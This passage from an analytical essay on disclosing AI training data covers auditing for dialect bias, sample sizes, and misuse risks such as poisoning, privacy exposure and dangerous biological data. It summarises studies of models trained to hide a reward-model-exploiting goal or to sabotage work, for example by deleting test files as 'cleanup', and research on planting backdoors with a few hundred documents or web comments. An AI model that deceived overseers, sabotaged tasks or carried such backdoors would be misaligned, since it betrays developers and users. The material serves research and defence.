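She should therefore test the model as well, perhaps before asking for any data. Cofone and Strandburg recommend starting with error rates for each group, which a firm can disclose without helping its competitors. A large disparity would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the firm would have to explain the disparity or rebut the presumption. Their opening example is Amazon's tool for screening job applications, which systematically disadvantaged women. To test a language model, an auditor could ask it the same questions in the standard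 language and in a dialect, then compare the share of correct answers.

### Looking for a hidden goal

Some of the best evidence that the bulk of a corpus does not determine a model's behaviour comes from models that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Anthropic uses such models in auditing games, which test whether auditors can find a fault that the organisers already know about. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, and to conceal this.

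Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors cannot repeat the same auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues have since published a replica of the model with its datasets, so outsiders can now compare audits done with and without the data.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 game in which an auditor tried to identify sabotaging models from their behaviour. The researchers trained three copies of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and a fourth on harmless documents, and left the original unchanged. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. The agent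 alone flagged only one saboteur, because averaging its scores obscured the incriminating transcripts. The test was easy because the saboteurs were not trained to hide.

All five models were pre-trained on the same corpus, and three of them learned to sabotage from a comparatively small amount of later training. Even the most thorough audit of the pre-training text would have found no difference between the five.

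The post-training data would have helped more, though not equally for each model. Treutlein and colleagues told a model to commit sabotage, deleted that instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained copies of the model on the remaining answers. One copy was also trained on documents describing the sabotage, and a keyword search would find those documents at once. In other examples, the sabotage was a command that deleted test files under the label "Clean up test data directory", or a recommendation of account settings that would not work. A reader could easily take either for an ordinary mistake.

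### Traits that inspection would miss

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

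The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased texts on unrelated subjects. After training on faithful paraphrases, students chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often. When the texts contradicted the teacher's preference, the increase was still 18.1 points, although an auditor who read every document would have expected the reverse. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that a representative corpus is not sufficient.

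There are limits to how far this applies to commercial models. The student usually has to start out identical to the teacher, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but finds that its strength depends on the trait, task and model, with no effect in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new tasks, but when the task was summarising texts, a preference for whales almost always transferred and one for giraffes never did.

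Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a fixed model. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. The results on the eight new tasks cannot refute this, because those experiments also used LoRA. If the title is right, the danger lies mostly in fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people cannot see these patterns and must use the model itself to find them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. For this risk, one line in a provenance record could help an auditor more than the full text. That line has to name the exact model version, not just "ChatGPT", because the effect depends on how closely the model that produced the data is related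 to the model trained on it.

### How many documents to read

Ordinary bias in a corpus is easier to find, and an auditor can measure much of it from random samples. Suppose she wants to know what share of a corpus is in Welsh. She expects about 1% and wants an answer within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If p is the expected share and e is the margin of error, the number of documents she needs is

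$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.01\times0.99}{0.001^2}\approx 38{,}000$$

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. In the example corpus of four billion documents, a sample of 38,000 is about one in 105,000 and, at 6,000 characters per document, would take up about 230 megabytes. The developer would have to draw the sample in a way that neither side can steer. It should also sample documents in proportion to how often the model saw each one, or the sample would miss any extra weight the developer gave to some documents.

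The same sample is much less informative about smaller groups:

| Share of the corpus | Documents expected among 38,000 | Sample needed to estimate the share to within a tenth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 380,000 |
| 0.0125% (the dialect in the running example) | 5 | 3.1 million |
| 0.007% (African American Language in RedPajama) | 3 | 5.5 million |

The researcher can see from five documents that her dialect is rare, but not why. She needs a second sample of 38,000 from the two billion documents that the filter removed, where she should expect to find about 28 in the dialect. Each document in the kept sample represents about 105,000 documents, and each one in the removed sample represents about 53,000, so she would estimate that the filter removed roughly three-quarters of the dialect's documents. Because the counts are so small, the true rate could be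 anywhere between about 50% and 90%. Even 50% is well above the 33% removal rate for all documents.

One sample of removed text may not be enough if a developer uses several filters. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reports how much each filtering step removed from a pool of roughly 256 billion web documents. Length rules removed 40% of the pool, symbol rules 22%, and a rule against banned words in web addresses 0.9%. Few developers document their filtering so well, but these figures don't show whose pages each rule removed. The banned-word rule most resembles the one that caused the trouble in C4, yet a random sample of 38,000 removed documents would include only about 450 that this rule removed. An auditor would do better with a separate sample from each step.

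The filter's code shows why it removed a page, which no sample can show. By running the code on 1,000 pages in her dialect, the researcher could also estimate the removal rate to within about three percentage points, however rare the dialect is in the corpus. But the estimate depends on which pages she picks. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on African American Language from three sources. Eleven filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversation than tweets or song lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than song lyrics. A researcher who tested only transcripts would underestimate how often most of these filters remove song lyrics. She needs the sample of removed text to see what kinds of pages the filter processed in practice.

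Random samples of the training data can reveal a developer's data mix to its rivals. From 38,000 random documents, a rival could estimate the share of code in the corpus to within half a percentage point. A developer that wants to hide its data mix would have the auditor read the documents in an enclave and take out only the figures for the groups she is studying.

### What rare groups still need

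The calculation for the dialect assumed that the researcher could recognise it perfectly. If she used a classifier that mistakes one ordinary page in 1,000 for the dialect, it would flag about 38 wrong pages in the kept sample along with the five right ones, and she would think the dialect nearly nine times as common as it is. So someone who speaks the dialect has to read the 43 flagged pages, which takes about an hour.

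For a better estimate, the developer could run the classifier over the whole corpus, report how many pages it flagged, and draw 400 of them at random. A speaker of the dialect who reads those 400 can estimate, to within five percentage points, what fraction is really in the dialect, and the researcher can multiply that fraction by the number flagged. She would do the same for the removed text. This requires far less reading than a sample of three million documents. It does not count the pages the classifier missed, which are too rare to find by random sampling. To estimate those, she has to test the classifier on pages she knows are in the dialect.

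Metadata can narrow the search when no good classifier exists. In the Slovak corpus, 0.12% of the documents were Czech pages labelled as Slovak, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. But all the Czech pages belonged to one of three small groups that Šuppa and colleagues could pick out without reading any text, such as the 3% of pages on which language-recognition programs disagreed. A sample of 300 from the right group would contain about a dozen or more. The auditor can ask for such a sample only if the developer has told her which scores and labels it keeps for each page.

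After finding the pages, an auditor still has to judge how they portray people. Deas and colleagues recruited three speakers, who largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text but agreed no more often than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype. An auditor who hires one reader to judge stereotypes will get a clear answer, but a second reader might well give a different one.

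## How disclosed training data can be misused

The auditor studying a dialect wants page addresses, filter code and samples of removed text. If the developer publishes them, people with worse intentions get them too. The risk depends on what those people are trying to do and how much of the same information they could find elsewhere. The table uses Shen and colleagues' levels of disclosure: documentation of the dataset (1a) and its supply chain (1b), membership queries (2a), samples (2b) and the full corpus (2c).

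| Harm | What the misuser must learn | Level that supplies it | What he can learn without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal data | A private fact about a named person | 2c, sometimes 2b; 2a confirms a guess | Whatever is still online, and some of what the model memorised |
| Planting harmful text | Which sources the developer will use, and how it filters them | 1a and 1b | That most developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia |
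| Access to dangerous material | The technical content, ideally already sorted | 2c, or a list of removed documents | The published scientific literature |
| Copying by rivals | Sources, proportions and filters | A detailed 1a, 2b or 2c | Open recipes, and estimates from the tokenizer |
| Tuning to known tests | The test questions | 2b or 2c, if private questions have leaked into the corpus | Most tests, because their owners publish them |

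### Personal data

Stalkers and fraudsters need facts attached to names, such as addresses or diagnoses. Documentation won't give them these, and a random sample would do so only by luck. The full corpus would, but they could find much of the same material with a search engine, since most of it came from public web pages. The corpus would add pages that their owners have since deleted and text that was never public, such as users' conversations with a chatbot.

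Membership queries are harder to judge because a victim and a stalker can use the same query. Shen and colleagues point out that a person needs level 2a to find out whether a developer used her details, but anyone else can also type in her name and a guess about her health. Besides limiting queries, a developer could answer questions about a person only after she proves her identity. Published statistics can also expose individuals, though adding noise to the statistics removes most of that risk.

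A developer that releases a model but keeps its training data secret can still expose some of that data, and can't choose which parts. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, note that a finished model can repeat training text word for word or put a real person's phone number into a new sentence. They devised a score, calculated during training, that shows how much the finished model could reveal about each training item. The score measures the risk but doesn't reduce it. They found that some items were far more exposed than others.

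### Planted text

An attacker can also try to put text into a corpus so that the model learns something harmful. One aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus to plant a backdoor that would make the model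 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

In the example corpus of four billion documents, 250 planted documents would be one in 16 million. A random sample of 38,000, enough to measure the share of Welsh, would have about one chance in 420 of containing any of them, so a bias audit would find planted text only by accident.

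Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. In a separate experiment on post-training data, a backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their percentage. The result is alarming mainly because corpora are growing, which gives attackers more places to put their text, while the amount they need stays about the same.

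### Whether secrecy keeps planted text out

Developers can argue that an attacker who doesn't know their sources has to guess where to plant malicious data. That would be a good reason for secrecy if the sources were hard to guess.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how far an attacker would get with no access to a developer's data, code or model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They looked at text that strangers can add to other people's web pages, such as comments. Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced those comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, not on live sites, and ran the copies through the published processing steps for Ai2's Dolma 3. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying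 these three rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

An attacker would still have to try a very large number of pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that praised one company over a competitor, and found that ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the shift towards the favoured company fell from 19 percentage points to under three.

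The estimate undercuts most of the argument for secrecy, because it is based on an attacker who had only public knowledge. Secrecy still offers some protection. Graf and colleagues accept that open developers give an attacker more to work with by publishing their exact sources and filters, and that nobody has yet measured how much this helps. They also warn that planted text can make up a larger share of what is online in a smaller language. An attacker could use a table of language counts, of the kind a bias auditor would like, to find the easiest targets, though he could learn roughly the same from Common Crawl.

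The risk depends more on when a developer discloses its sources than on whether it does. If it publishes them after it has finished collecting, an attacker can't use the list against that corpus, but could use it against the next one if the developer returns to the same sources.

Openness also helps defenders. Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker must act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Outsiders can join the inspection only if they can see the data. But inspection can miss planted data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on the discovery that models can pick up traits from data with no visible sign of them. Its planted data survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every item. Even someone who knew exactly how the planted data had got there could not filter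 it out. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well. Outside readers would probably catch clumsy attacks and miss the best ones, which is still better than having no outside readers.

The case for secrecy is strongest for lists of links. Some developers publish web addresses and leave each user to download the content, so that later downloads leave out pages their owners have deleted. But addresses change hands, and whoever controls one decides what the next user downloads. An attacker here depends on disclosure, because the list shows which addresses people will download from. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), tampering with 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 images, would cost about $60. A developer can prevent this by publishing a fingerprint of each file beside its address, so that users can reject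 any file that has changed. This also excludes pictures that an owner has merely resized.

### LAION-5B

The best-known public release to do serious harm, and also make that harm possible to discover, was the same kind of list. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. LAION did not host the images, so anyone who wanted them had to download them from the original sites.

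In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links in the LAION-5B image dataset led to images of child sexual abuse. He found them without looking at the pictures, by comparing fingerprints of the images with child-protection organisations' databases of known abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had probably been storing illegal images without knowing it, and companies had trained models on images from some of the same links.

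LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links after checking the list against data from child-protection bodies, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Many of those links were probably already dead, because these organisations work continually to have child abuse material taken down.

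Thiel could find the images only because the list was public. If a company had scraped the same images for a secret corpus, no outsider could have found them. But for more than a year, the list also spread the images to people who didn't want them and was available to anyone who did. Withdrawing the list did not remove the copies already made.

The images could also have been found without publishing the dataset. A few trusted organisations held the fingerprint databases, and LAION could have asked one of them to check its list before release, as it did for the second version. A developer with a secret corpus could do the same. This would reverse the roles in a membership query, since the outsider supplies a list of forbidden items and the developer learns which ones it has. The check only finds material that somebody has already catalogued, so finding new kinds of abuse still requires people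 who can explore the data.

### Dangerous technical material

A full corpus may contain technical text that could help someone make a weapon. Nearly all of it will be available elsewhere, since developers collected it from the web and from scientific journals. The corpus would therefore offer a misuser only convenience, and not much of it, because the text would be scattered among billions of documents. A collection already sorted by subject would be more useful to a misuser, and developers produce one when they filter out dangerous material.

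O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied what such filtering achieves in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms. A gentler version passed those documents to a classifier, which let many of them back in. On multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind, the unfiltered model got 53% right and the model with the strictest filter got 40%, while guessing would give 25%. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

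The filtering was also hard to undo. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training on the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of such training. However, they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step attack costs less than $100 if the attacker has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main bottleneck for a real attacker. They used an existing research collection of 24,453 papers, which cost over $200,000 to make along with its accompanying tests. A developer that publishes the data it filtered out of its corpus therefore gives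 attackers the material whose scarcity its safeguard depends on.

### Is a list of what was filtered a guide?

How much a disclosed list of removed data helps someone who wants to misuse it depends on what the list contains. A statement that the developer removed text about dangerous virology gives them no help, and a list of search terms gives very little. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random 100 of their 6,178 terms, and the sample includes "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", which any biology student knows.

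The better a filter is, the more dangerous it would be to publish a list of the documents it removed. The strict filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents, or about 35 million. Most were surely harmless, since in one test more than half of the documents the term list flagged were false alarms. Their most selective version removed 0.94%, or just under four million. A list of what a perfect filter removed would be a short catalogue of the most dangerous documents in the corpus. Publishing every document's danger score would be nearly as bad, because anyone could sort the documents by score. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the removed documents. Withholding them protects less than it would for a private corpus, because they started from a public web corpus.

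The bias auditor needs samples of the removed text, some of which could be dangerous to publish. The developer could publish samples of what the quality and language filters removed, and let her read what the danger filter removed only in an enclave. She could still take out counts, such as how many of the pages the danger filter rejected were in her dialect. Her audit should cover that filter because a crude list of medical terms would remove text such as public health advice in a minority language.

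### Graded access to biological data

The problem is more serious for models that biologists use. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from words. Their developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data to prevent people from using the model to design more dangerous viruses.

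Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether removing viral proteins from training data limits what a model can do with them. They trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights, on a public protein database, with and without the viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, and the gap widened with model size. On other proteins they did about as well as the unfiltered models. Training the filtered models further on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability, at a cost of between $47 and $79 for the largest model. Because those sequences are public, a determined person could undo the filtering cheaply. The tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody knows how that translates into an ability to cause harm.

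One result does favour controls on data. Models trained without data on a particular family of viruses mostly stayed weak on that family, even when trained on others. If data about a dangerous family were hard to get, filtering might keep models weak on that family.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting biological data according to five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, Level 2 covers data on what lets viruses spread between species, and Level 3 covers data on what makes them dangerous to humans. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms. The scheme concentrates on newly created data, since nobody can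 take back what is already public. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share data fast.

Bloomfield and colleagues match the controls to the data's sensitivity level. For data that researchers may take away, they suggest access logs, limits on download volume, hidden marks that identify the source of a leak, and decoy records that no honest project would need. The most sensitive data would stay in trusted research environments run under the Five Safes framework, where scientists bring their code to the data. If someone trains a model there on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay there too. This extends the output check to model weights, which can retain what the model learned from the data.

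The scheme's weak point is how it sorts data. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are much more useful to a model than the virus's genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach improves, the higher access levels will protect the wrong data. The UK Biobank breach shows that even a supervised platform can leak data when nobody checks the outputs. Still, biological data suits graded access better than a web corpus does, because laboratories produce it deliberately, know what it is, and can classify it before anyone else has a copy.

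### Copying by rivals

Detailed documentation of training data could reveal a developer's training recipe to rivals, even if the developer released none of the data. Rivals would most want to know about the small, carefully chosen datasets used late in training. Shen and colleagues think even membership queries might reveal parts of a proprietary process, presumably because a rival could test which sites and datasets are in the corpus.

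Without any disclosure, someone can still estimate the mix of training data from the tokenizer or start from a published recipe. O'Brien and colleagues started from a recipe. For the last stage of training, they followed the structure of Ai2's mixture for OLMo 2, with half web pages and half specialised material, and added more science. All their pre-training runs fitted within a $476,000 computing contract. Ai2 presumably publishes its recipes so that others can reuse them in this way.

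It is hard to estimate how much a rival would gain from the training recipe of a leading commercial model, because no such recipe is public. The gain is probably real, since companies guard their recipes closely. But the harm is to one company's lead, and customers may benefit from the competition. Disclosure can also protect a developer against copying. For example, a rule requiring every developer to name its sources of synthetic data would discourage rivals from breaking OpenAI's ban on training competing models on its output.

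### Tuning to known tests

Someone who tunes a model to a test needs the questions, and most tests can be downloaded. This person is usually the model's developer, so keeping the training data secret hides the cheating. Disclosing the data adds to the risk mainly when it contains questions that their owner meant to keep private, for instance because someone tried them on a chatbot. Other developers who reuse the data may then train on those questions unintentionally.

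Developers can also tune training data to a test honestly. O'Brien and colleagues say they added scientific text to the last stage of training partly so that their unfiltered model would do well on the biology test and give them a strong baseline. They also took their filter's terms from a collection that includes the papers behind the test questions, so the drop in score probably overstates how much related knowledge the filter removed. Readers can allow for this only because the paper explains where the filter's terms came from.

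The test had another flaw. Three other models could choose the right answer to 405 of its 1,273 questions from the four options alone. With those questions removed, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%.

Test owners and auditors have more to keep secret than developers do. If a researcher published the questions she uses to compare a model's performance in the standard language and in her dialect, a developer could train on them and close the gap on her test without closing it elsewhere. If a rule for detecting contamination were published, a dishonest developer could reword test questions in its training data until the rule no longer flagged them. The researcher can publish her method and some example questions, and keep the rest secret until the developer has finished the model she wants to test.

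### Lawsuits and other lawful consequences

Developers who call disclosure dangerous often have lawsuits in mind, but a novelist who finds her book in a list of sources and sues is not misusing the list. If she wins, the developer had already injured her, and she only learned of it through the disclosure. When a stalker uses disclosed data or someone tampers with a link list, the injury comes after the disclosure and partly because of it. It is also not misuse when a developer is fined for breaking data protection law, gets bad publicity for biased filters, or has its crawler blocked by website owners who have learned its name.

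Developers pay legal costs even when they defeat a claim in court. Those costs are a fair argument for clear rules on what data developers may use, but not for withholding information from people who may have claims.

Copying by rivals is a borderline case of misuse. Trade secret law protects against theft, and a competitor who builds on a legally required summary has stolen nothing. xAI has argued in court that forced publication destroys trade secret protection, but that is a complaint about the legislature's requirement rather than about competitors who use the summary.

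The risk of misuse and the risk of a lawsuit call for opposite remedies. To guard against misuse, a developer can restrict who sees the data, delay publication, or release counts instead of text. If the real worry is a lawsuit, these restrictions mostly keep the evidence from the people it concerns. California's penalties for disclosing too little are also small compared with copyright damages, and Shen and colleagues want penalties to be proportional to the scale of the violation.
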